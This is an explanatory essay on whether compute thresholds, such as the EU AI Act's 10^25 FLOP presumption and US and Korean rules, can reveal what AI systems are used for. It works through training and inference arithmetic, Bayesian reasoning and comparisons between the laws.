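# Whether compute thresholds can identify the uses of AI systems

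## What is a compute threshold, and what would count as identifying a use?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty or closer regulatory scrutiny applies. "Compute" means both computing power and the amount of computation done with it. The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Other proposals would monitor the chips that AI runs on.

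A computer multiplies two numbers in the same way whether the result ends up in a chemistry lesson or in a forged invoice. How much people can learn about an AI system's uses from a count of such operations depends partly on how the operations are counted and partly on what "use" means. Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of "use".

### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A FLOP total counts operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on the role of compute in AI regulation, gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at full speed for a week, or two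 for half a week, would therefore perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

People often confuse a count of operations with a rate per second, because many write "FLOPs" for both. In the comments on *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, readers were unsure whether a figure of 10^23 for GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, was a count or a rate. One of them settled it by noting that the fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 10^18 FLOP per second, so the figure had to be a count.

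### Training and inference

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training sets their values. The developer's computers run text through the model to get a guess at the next token (a word or piece of a word), measure how wrong the guess was, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the next guess. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. During inference, which comes after training, the parameters stay fixed and the model produces outputs in response to requests.

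Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the arithmetic behind the two standard estimates:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

The 2 is the number of operations per parameter needed to process one token, because the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. This is called the forward pass, and it is all that inference requires. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a model for computer code, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because the computer has to calculate corrections with respect to both the parameters and the inputs of each layer. That adds four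 operations per parameter, which brings the total for training to six.

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same total. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) also let developers estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that peak reached in practice. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 400 trillion FLOP/s each, or 41% of their peak. At that rate, the whole cluster performs about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP every second and would need about 67 days without a break to reach Meta's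 total. The Commission wants estimates to be accurate within 30%. Heim and Koessler think the exact method is not critical, since the compute used in large training runs has grown about fourfold a year.

Inference on the same model takes about 810 billion FLOP per token. A 500-token reply therefore takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP, or about a second on one of Meta's chips at the speed it reached in training, though chips tend to be less efficient at inference. Each reply uses a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but the total grows with every reply. Training takes six operations per parameter per token and inference takes two, so total inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as Meta trained it on, or about 47 trillion.

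Both formulas are approximations that leave out the computation needed to relate each token to the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. Under Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, this computation adds about 4% for Llama 3.1 405B at 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of the training, and about two-thirds when the model's 128,000-token window is full. Some newer models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network. For these, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only the parameters active for a given token.

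A compute total also doesn't show how large a model is, because the same total can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 20 tokens per parameter as the ratio that minimizes error for a fixed amount of training compute, and adds that developers often go far beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to run. Two models with equal totals may therefore differ in size many times over.

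### What a rule can measure

The amount in a threshold can belong to a model, a machine or a customer.

For a model, a compute threshold counts the computation in one training run. The EU's threshold works this way, and so did the 10^26 figure in US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which is no longer in force. There is disagreement about what counts as part of a run. The AI Act includes the generation of synthetic training data and fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after the main run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% in the models they knew of in 2024. Under either definition, the count stops when the model goes into service. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of how governments might regulate inference, found that every threshold regime it examined tied duties to training compute and none tied them to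 inference.

A threshold for hardware is based on the performance of a chip or of a cluster (many chips that work together as one computer), measured as a rate. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce international AI agreements, mention FLOP/s and "total processing performance", a rating based on a chip's speed and numerical precision. The US order also required reports on clusters above a certain capacity, which a cluster may exceed before anyone has switched it on. Heim and Koessler point out that such a duty applies to mere possession of hardware, which the owner can use to train models or to run them.

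For a customer, the rule adds up the computation they rent from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers in its data centres. The provider knows how many chips the customer booked and for how long. Multiplying these by the speed of the chips gives the most computation the customer could have performed. A customer who rents 1,000 A100s for a week can perform at most about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and in practice will perform a good deal less, as Meta's 41% suggests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of policy options, lists reports from cloud providers among the ways to give governments a view of AI development. But a booking may be for something other than training, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that compute-based regulation assumes, without saying so, that providers can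 recognise the relevant training among everything else their customers do.

### Five things one might want to know

Suppose a cloud company runs one general-purpose model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, for three customers. A school has built an algebra tutor on it. A bank uses it to estimate from loan applications whether each applicant will repay. A fraudster uses it to write e-mails in the bank's name asking customers to confirm their passwords. Someone who wants to know what is going on in the company's data centre might want any of five facts.

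| Level | School | Bank | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload class | AI inference | AI inference | AI inference |
| Kind of model | General-purpose language model | General-purpose language model | General-purpose language model |
| Capability | Solves equations, assesses documents, writes fluent letters | The same | The same |
| Application | Tutoring | Credit assessment | E-mail to bank customers |
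| Purpose | Pupils who understand algebra | Loans that borrowers repay | Theft |

A chip's workload class is the broad kind of computation it is running: AI training, AI inference or something else. All three customers are running inference. Chips in the next hall would fall into other classes if the cloud company were using them to train a new model, or if weather forecasters were using them to simulate storms.

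Kinds of model differ in breadth. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products, while a specialised one does a single job such as transcribing speech. Compute is only a partial guide to this difference. The Commission's worked examples include a language model and an image generator trained with nearly the same amount of compute, 1.3 × 10^23 and 10^23 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model must exceed 10^23 FLOP and also be able to produce language, images or video. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, specialised models for tasks such as weather forecasting fall outside the definition even above that threshold.

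Capability means what a model can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The bank's model could teach algebra, and the school's could write the fraudster's e-mails, unless the operator has added safeguards that prevent it. EU lawmakers had capability in mind when they set their threshold. In a recital to the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, they call training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

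The three customers first differ in their application, the task or sector in which someone uses a system. Some legal duties depend on the application. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system to evaluate people's creditworthiness must first assess the effect on their fundamental rights. The bank has this duty because it evaluates borrowers, but the school using the same model does not.

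Purpose is what the person using the system is trying to achieve, and it can differ even when the application is the same. A bank's service desk may well use the model to write e-mails asking customers to update their details. A fraudster using the model will make his e-mails look as much like the bank's as he can. The two purposes differ in what the sender intends to do with the reply.

### Which of these is a use?

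When people ask what an AI system is used for, they ordinarily mean its application or purpose. "Inference" would be a poor answer, and so would "it is a general-purpose model", which means the use is still open. A list of capabilities is also a poor answer, because it covers everything the customer might do without identifying what he is doing. In the table, the rows above "Application" are the same for all three customers, so someone who knows only those rows cannot tell the fraudster, the school and the bank apart.

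Heim and Koessler make a related distinction between a model, meaning the parameters and source code, and a system, which includes everything around them, such as the interface customers use. Training compute is a property of the model, but applications are developed as part of the system built around it, often by a company that had no part in the training.

The phrase "identifying a use" is clearer if we reserve it for an AI system's application and purpose. An inspector who learns that a cluster is training an AI model, and not rendering a film, has identified a use of the chips, but how the AI system is used is a further fact. Under a treaty that forbids large training runs, the inspector may not need to know that fact. When Koopmanschap and Barten write about verifying chip activity, they want to catch prohibited workloads.

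Much of the literature does not separate use from capability and workload class, so writers can seem to contradict one another when they do not. Sastry and colleagues write that governing compute can increase visibility into "AI capabilities and use". The methods they list are estimates of developers' capabilities from public figures on compute, reports on training, a registry of chips, and workload monitoring that protects the client's privacy. Most of these bear on capability and workload class, so the claim will seem modest to a reader worried about secret training runs but much too strong to one worried about fraud. Heim and Koessler call compute a "crude proxy" for capabilities and an "even cruder" one for the risk of large-scale harm, and want it used only as an initial filter. *Beyond Training* also accepts thresholds as a pre-screen for capable models but denies that they govern anything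 that happens once training is over.

That does not resolve every dispute, because the levels are not independent. Facts about a model's capabilities rule out some uses, since nobody can run an e-mail fraud in Polish with a model that cannot write Polish. But such facts rule out very few uses of a model as versatile as Llama 3.1 405B.

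## How much can an amount of computation reveal about purpose?

An inspector can measure how much computation a customer has performed, but that amount supports one explanation of the customer's purpose over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Similarly, a size 45 footprint helps the police tell two suspects apart if one wears a 45 and the other a 38, but not if both wear a 45.

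Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of one possibility divided by the probability of another. For two uses, A and B:

- Odds of A against B after the measurement = odds before it × likelihood ratio
- Likelihood ratio = probability of the measured amount under A ÷ probability of the same amount under B

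The odds before the measurement come from the base rate, which is how common each use is in general. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a fraudster, so the odds of fraud start at 1 to 999. If the measured amount is ten times as probable for a fraudster as for an honest customer, the odds rise to 10 to 999, which still leaves about 100 honest customers for every fraudster among those with that measurement. If the amount is equally probable for both, the odds stay at 1 to 999, however precise the measurement.

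### One model, two uses

Suppose two people send requests to the same 70-billion-parameter language model. One asks for a poem and the other for a fraudulent e-mail, and the model processes 1,000 tokens for each. By the formula for inference, each request takes

2 × (70 × 10^9) × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP

When two uses of an AI system require the same amount of computation, the measured amount is equally probable under either use. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the measurement does not change the odds of one use over the other.

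Poems and frauds usually differ in length and number, so the total computation can help tell them apart. A batch of 100,000 fraudulent e-mails takes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, and since hardly anybody orders 100,000 poems, a total of that size is evidence for bulk mail over poetry. But the inspector has learnt only the volume of text, and a bank that writes to 100,000 customers produces the same volume. A likelihood ratio compares two particular uses, and someone looking for fraud needs to compare it with the honest business that the fraudster imitates. For those two uses, the ratio stays close to 1.

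### When uses need models of different sizes

The ratio moves away from 1 when two uses need different models and the models differ in size. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, keeps a public database of more than 3,600 models with estimates of their training compute. A list of notable language and vision models that Epoch AI drew from it runs to September 2025 and gives these counts:

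| Kind of model | At least 10^23 FLOP | At least 10^25 FLOP | At least 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 90 | 11 | 0 |
| Language and vision | 28 | 12 | 3 |
| Vision only (images or video) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The list provides enough data to calculate an actual likelihood ratio. From the start of 2020, it includes 148 language-only models, of which 90 (61%) reached 10^23 FLOP, and 27 vision-only models, of which 3 (11%) did. The language models were therefore about 5.5 times as likely as the vision models to reach that total. If one of these 175 models is picked at random, the odds that it is a language model are 148 to 27, which also happens to be about 5.5 to 1. Learning that its training reached 10^23 FLOP raises those odds to 30 to 1, the same as the ratio of 90 to 3 in the table.

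That is evidence, but the ratio is rough because only three vision models are above the threshold. It also seems to be shrinking. Among models published since the start of 2023, 63 of 69 language models and 3 of 6 vision models are above 10^23, a ratio of about 1.8. Six vision models are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect the ratio to shrink as compute gets cheaper, because more models of every kind cross a fixed threshold and crossing it distinguishes them less.

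The kind of model that a large compute total indicates can also change completely. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that the first two models above 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017 and which played the board game Go. Every model above that total in 2017 played games. By April 2024, 69 of the 81 models that Rahman, Owen and You had confirmed above it were language models, another five combined language with vision, and no more game-playing models had appeared. That October, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 221 models, including some whose compute Epoch could not confirm, and 198 of them were language models.

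Models in domains other than language become rarer as compute increases. Epoch AI searched for every publicly disclosed model above 10^25 FLOP and had found 33 by about the middle of 2025. Thirty of them handle language, alone or with other kinds of data. The other three (OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3) make video. Their developers had not published the compute, so Epoch included them based on their output and the developers' resources. It found no image generators and no audio, biology or game-playing models on that scale.

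Few biological models exceed 10^23 FLOP, which was the US order's special threshold for biological data. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts xTrimoPGLM-100B, a model trained on protein sequences, at six times that amount. In Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a February 2026 survey of 1,196 models, training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP where it is known, and the largest models use about a hundredth as much as the leading general models. Within biology, according to Epoch AI, the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

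All these totals are estimates. Epoch AI considers its "confident" figures accurate to within a factor of 3 and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30, so a speculative 10^25 could mean anything from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. Its two lists from 2025 give different figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 2.1 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^25, one above 10^26 and the other below. The largest known training run in its September 2026 summary is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, but developers often keep such figures secret.

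A domain is also not the same as an application. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026), which republishes Epoch's figures, describes its domains as the "specific area, application, or field" a model is designed for. Yet the categories are mostly kinds of data, such as language, speech and video, and one model may count under several. The list has no category for weather, so a large weather model would have to go under "Other". "Language" covers a school's algebra tutor, a bank's credit assessments and a fraudster's e-mails. A likelihood ratio of 5.5 between language and vision is therefore evidence about the kind of model, but it does not change the relative odds of those three uses.

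### Compute, then model, then use

A developer uses compute, data and algorithms to produce a model, which people then put to use. If training compute affects that use only through the model, it can never reveal more about the use than the model itself does, and someone who already knows the model learns nothing further about its use from the compute total.

Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. Call the training compute C, the model M and the use U. The mutual information I(M; U) is the average reduction in uncertainty about the use that comes from learning which model it is. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The inequality is

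I(C; U) ≤ I(M; U)

The proof takes two lines. One can learn the model first and the compute second, or the other way round, and end up with the same total information about the use (the vertical bar means "once one already knows"):

- I(C, M; U) = I(M; U) + I(C; U | M)
- I(C, M; U) = I(C; U) + I(M; U | C)

The last term in the first line is zero because compute adds no information about use once the model is known. The last term in the second line cannot be negative because, on average, learning something never increases uncertainty. Setting the two lines equal gives I(C; U) = I(M; U) − I(M; U | C), which is at most I(M; U).

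In the example of the cloud company, all three customers use Llama 3.1 405B, so the model's name doesn't help distinguish them. The inequality implies that the model's training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, doesn't help either, no matter how precisely we measure it.

In most real cases, the compute total reveals much less about purpose than the model itself would, because very different models can have similar totals, as the European Commission's examples of a language model and an image generator do. A threshold reveals even less, because knowing only whether a model is above or below 10^25 FLOP provides at most one bit of information, while identifying one use among 1,000 equally likely ones takes about ten bits.

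The argument covers only training compute. The amount of inference compute depends directly on use, because inference happens when somebody uses the model. The total inference compute for 100,000 e-mails could therefore count as evidence of bulk mail.

### When the planned use sets the budget

The argument's weak point is its assumption about the order of events. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, as Epoch AI notes in a 2025 article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. They may make that decision with a particular use in mind. If they do, the plan influences both the compute and the use, so the compute total can carry information about the use that the model doesn't contain.

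Suppose a company trains two chatbots on the same sort of text, one for its own website with a budget of 10^23 FLOP and one for a school system with a budget of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Either could do the other's job fairly well, so an inspector who tried both might not be able to tell which was which. An inspector who knew the budgets could tell from the compute totals alone. In this case compute carries more information about use than the model does, so I(C; U) is greater than I(M; U). The inequality fails because its premise is false.

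Small models are faster and cheaper to run than large ones, so some developers train a small model to imitate a large one's outputs, a process called distillation. Others train a small model on extra text for the same reason. Someone who knows both a model's size and its training compute can therefore sometimes infer that the developer expected a great many requests.

But the number of requests a developer expects is a measure of volume, not purpose. An inspector could infer a subject or purpose from a compute budget only if developers set different budgets for different purposes and the inspector knew which went with which. That is plausible for a model built for one job, such as AlphaGo, but much less so for a general-purpose model, because its developer does not know most of its uses when setting the budget. The fraudster had no part in planning Meta's training run, so the size of that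 run cannot reflect what he wanted.

### Ruling out and ruling in

The amount of compute used to train a model can rule out a particular use, although it is poor evidence for one. Suppose that use A needs a model trained with at least an amount c of compute. If the use is A, the probability of observing a total below c is zero. Observing such a total therefore makes the likelihood ratio zero and reduces the odds of A to zero, however high they were before.

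A total above c is much weaker evidence. Every model used for A is above c, so the likelihood ratio in favour of A over another use, B, is 1 divided by the share of B's models that are also above c. If half of B's models are above c, the ratio is 2, and if all of them are, it is 1. A total above c would establish that the use was A only if no other use ever involved so large a model. General-purpose models do not meet this condition, because the model that can do the most demanding task can also do simpler ones, such as writing a poem.

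GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. An inspector in 2020 who knew that a laboratory had only 10^21 FLOP available could be confident that it had not trained a copy of GPT-3. If the figure had been 10^24 FLOP, the inspector would have known only that the laboratory could have trained one.

The same reasoning works for inference. An A100 chip can perform at most about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a customer who rented one for an hour could not have used a 70-billion-parameter model to write 100,000 e-mails of 1,000 tokens each, which would take more than twelve times as much computation. But a 3-billion-parameter model could write them all with about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or half an hour at full speed. To rule out the mailing altogether, the inspector would have to know that no smaller model writes well enough.

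An inspector who finds that someone has used little compute can rule out that they trained a large model, but not that they ran one somebody else trained. Of the 81 large models that Rahman and colleagues listed in 2024, developers had published 38 for anyone to download.

For some uses, c may be so low that it excludes almost nobody. Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute, but they list narrow, low-compute models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of that approach, and give specialised military AI as an example of a small-scale use that could pose major risks. c may also be low for biology. The lowest total in the 2026 survey is 10^17 FLOP, which an A100 at full speed could perform in about five minutes. Epoch AI thinks the availability and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute might matter even less for the capabilities relevant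 to misuse.

### Why better algorithms weaken the inference

Ruling out a use requires knowing c, the minimum compute that use needs, and c falls as researchers find ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Suppose a use needs a model trained with 10^23 FLOP and better algorithms halve that requirement every year. After three years, the requirement is about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a total of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would have ruled out the use at the start, no longer does.

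Epoch AI's estimates show that compute and capability are strongly linked, but within limits. When a developer had not published enough detail, Epoch estimated a language model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. For models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly close for a quantity that varies by many orders of magnitude. But Epoch calibrated the method only on models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because older models needed more compute to reach the same scores. It chose not to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, or to "reasoning" models, which generate long intermediate working before they answer.

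Regulators could account for steady progress in the main training run by lowering their thresholds from time to time. Epoch AI and its co-authors see a harder problem in the several other ways developers can now add capability, because nobody understands well how much each adds per operation. One of these is distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the performance of the model it imitated, with 3% of the training compute. A count of the smaller model's own training leaves out the larger model's training, which made that result possible.

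Reasoning training may also improve a model's performance while adding little to its training compute. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% and its reasoning model o1 scored 77%. One article suggests that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the additional training took less than 10% of the compute in GPT-4o's main run, though OpenAI has confirmed neither. Some of the gain came from letting o1 do more computation for each answer, which a training total does not include.

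Tools such as web search and coding environments improve what a model can do without further training. OpenAI's o3, for example, does considerably better with tools than without them. An inspector who established the minimum training compute for each use by testing o3 alone would wrongly rule out uses that become possible once someone connects it to a search engine.

Inferences from compute are safest for the newest capabilities, which, according to the article, will probably keep appearing first in the models with the most compute. A laboratory with a thousandth of the leaders' compute is unlikely to have trained a model that matches their latest. It is much harder to judge from its compute whether it can match their model from three years ago, and that older model may be good enough for e-mail fraud.

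## What do existing laws use compute thresholds to pick out?

Laws with compute thresholds mostly use them as a sign of how capable or versatile a model is. Where lawmakers cared about a subject or purpose, they wrote a separate condition for it.

One can test whether a compute threshold identifies a system's use by holding the compute fixed and changing the use. If the legal result changes, something other than the compute caused the change.

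### The EU's separate rules for purpose and capability

Under Article 6 of the EU's AI Act, an AI system counts as "high-risk" mainly because of what its provider intends it for, and Annex III lists such purposes in areas including education, hiring, credit, policing and border control. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Officials therefore learn the purpose from these documents, not from the amount of compute. A system that assesses people's creditworthiness is on the list whether the bank built it on Llama 3.1 405B or on a small model trained on a single chip. An algebra tutor is on the list if it grades pupils, but not if it only explains the subject. E-mail fraud isn't on the list, and a fraudster would be unlikely to state that purpose in a user manual.

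Compute appears in a different chapter, on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, such a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

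Such capabilities are hard to establish directly, so Article 51 presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold has them unless its provider shows otherwise. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities. Evidence about how customers use the model, for example that they use it only for algebra lessons, would seem to be irrelevant.

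Under the presumption, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold regardless of whether the cloud company's three customers are schools or fraudsters.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below 10^25 FLOP. Under Annex XIII, it should consider training compute along with the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, test results and the model's reach. The Act presumes a large reach once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is the closest the chapter comes to measuring use, but it counts users without distinguishing what they do with the model, so a bank that assesses loans counts the same as a company that forges invoices.

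### The 10^23 criterion and the models it leaves out

The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 51*, has no numerical threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a criterion that is easier to check, 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to produce language, images or video, but treat it only as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

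The Commission changed the figure substantially before settling on it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, gives the draft figure as 10^22 FLOP and describes it as a proxy for both generality and capability. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* suggests that the Commission's AI Office wanted a proxy because it regarded benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, as "too immature" to classify models reliably.

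The final threshold of 10^23 FLOP is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. By the formula for training compute, a model of that size would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's experts looked at eight reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold falls within that range, so at least one of the reference models is below it.

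Under the guidelines, a model can exceed the compute threshold and still not be general-purpose. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) describes two of the guidelines' examples, a model that transcribes speech into text and one that generates speech from text. Both meet the whole criterion, since they exceed 10^23 FLOP and produce language, but they are excluded because each was trained for a single task and can't competently do a wide range of others.

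artificialintelligenceact.eu adds models for image upscaling and gaming to the weather models mentioned earlier. These seem to fall at an earlier step. A weather model or a game-playing model need not generate language at all, and an upscaler makes images from other images, while the criterion concerns images made from text.

Excluding the transcription model requires knowing what its developer trained it to do. Under the draft guidelines, as Mason Hayes & Curran describe them, a developer could rebut the presumption by pointing to the type of training data or its other characteristics. That makes sense, because a collection of recordings paired with transcripts is good evidence of the model's intended task. The number of operations doesn't indicate the task, since a developer could use the same number to train a model on novels.

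The criterion can also miss models that belong in the category. A model below 10^23 FLOP may still be general-purpose if it is versatile enough, and Technology's Legal Edge notes that smaller, more efficient variants of a general-purpose model keep the larger model's classification. In both cases the Commission classifies the model by its generality, which the compute threshold is meant to indicate.

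The guidelines also use compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, this happens if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

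For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the fraudster downloads the model and trains it further on 10,000 genuine letters from the bank, at 500 tokens each, the usual formula gives about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the amount that would make him a provider. A school that trained its tutor on 10,000 algebra exercises of the same length would use the same amount of compute. The rule uses the compute that went into a modification as a rough guide to how much the model has changed, and does not consider what the model was changed to do.

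### South Korea's list of sectors

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also has one rule based on use and another based on compute. The first covers "high-impact" AI in listed areas, including energy, healthcare, hiring, loan decisions and the evaluation of schoolchildren. Providers of these systems must, among other things, arrange for human oversight and be able to explain the results. The second covers systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, a threshold the government set by decree. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and monitor safety incidents.

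A bank's credit system would be on the Korean list regardless of the size of its model. A chatbot could exceed the 10^26 FLOP threshold even if its developer had no listed sector in mind. A single system can fall under both rules, but officials then have to establish its use and its compute separately.

### An American threshold with a subject

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of powerful models to report to the federal government on their training, security and safety test results. Until the Department of Commerce worked out better technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins.

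The type of training data determined whether this rule would have covered new versions of GPT-3 and the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B. Both models are above the lower threshold and far below the higher one. While the order was in force, the developer of a new xTrimoPGLM-100B would have had to report it under this rule, but the developer of a new GPT-3 would not, because GPT-3 learned from ordinary text. The twofold difference in their training compute made no difference to the result. An official who knew only that a training run had used 5 × 10^23 operations could not have told whether the order applied.

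Even the data condition doesn't identify a model's purpose, because the same protein sequences can help laboratories design vaccines or toxins. The order's drafters used the data condition to select models by subject and the compute threshold to exclude the smaller models within that subject.

The order separately required reports on computing clusters in a single data centre that had fast connections between the machines and a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

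President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but its main threshold continued to influence legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high training thresholds in later American bills to the order. The order's biological threshold had less influence, and the state laws that followed set a single threshold for all subjects.

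### State laws and the size of the company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model, the American counterpart of the EU's general-purpose model, is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A giant weather model would presumably not count as a foundation model.

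Any developer of a frontier model must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025). The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

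New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and also has a $500 million revenue test, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern. It was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the other two.

A company's revenue, like the compute it uses, does not show whether its customers are writing poems or fraudulent e-mails. If a law adds a revenue test to its compute threshold, two companies could train identical models with 2 × 10^26 operations each, and the one with $600 million in revenue would have to publish a plan while the one with $400 million would not, even if their customers used the models in the same way. The test may be sensible for another reason, which is that it spares companies that might struggle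 with the paperwork.

The state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk cover particular harms, such as mass casualties and very large property damage, that a frontier model helps cause. A developer must consider these harms because its model exceeds the compute threshold, but exceeding it does not suggest that anybody is planning them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 and called its threshold an acceptable starting point. It also worried that the threshold might miss some powerful models, which is a concern about capability.

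### An order with no compute figure

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, departs most clearly from compute thresholds because it creates a category of "covered frontier models" without mentioning compute. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models score highly enough to be covered.

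Coverage has limited consequences. Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly rules out reading this as a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to determine the threshold.

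A test of cyber ability comes closer to identifying a subject area than a count of operations does. A model that writes poems well but can't find a flaw in a program would presumably not be covered, however much compute went into it. But the test still measures what a model can do. A security team that repairs flaws and a criminal who exploits them need much the same skill in finding them, so the score can't distinguish between these two uses.

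Another section of the order tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, or to further another crime while doing so, under existing statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. This section would cover the fraudster if he used the passwords he has collected to get into customers' accounts. Prosecutors would have to prove what he did, whether or not the model he used was a covered one.

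### The bills before Congress

Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI by early December 2026, though several drafts existed. Any bills still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

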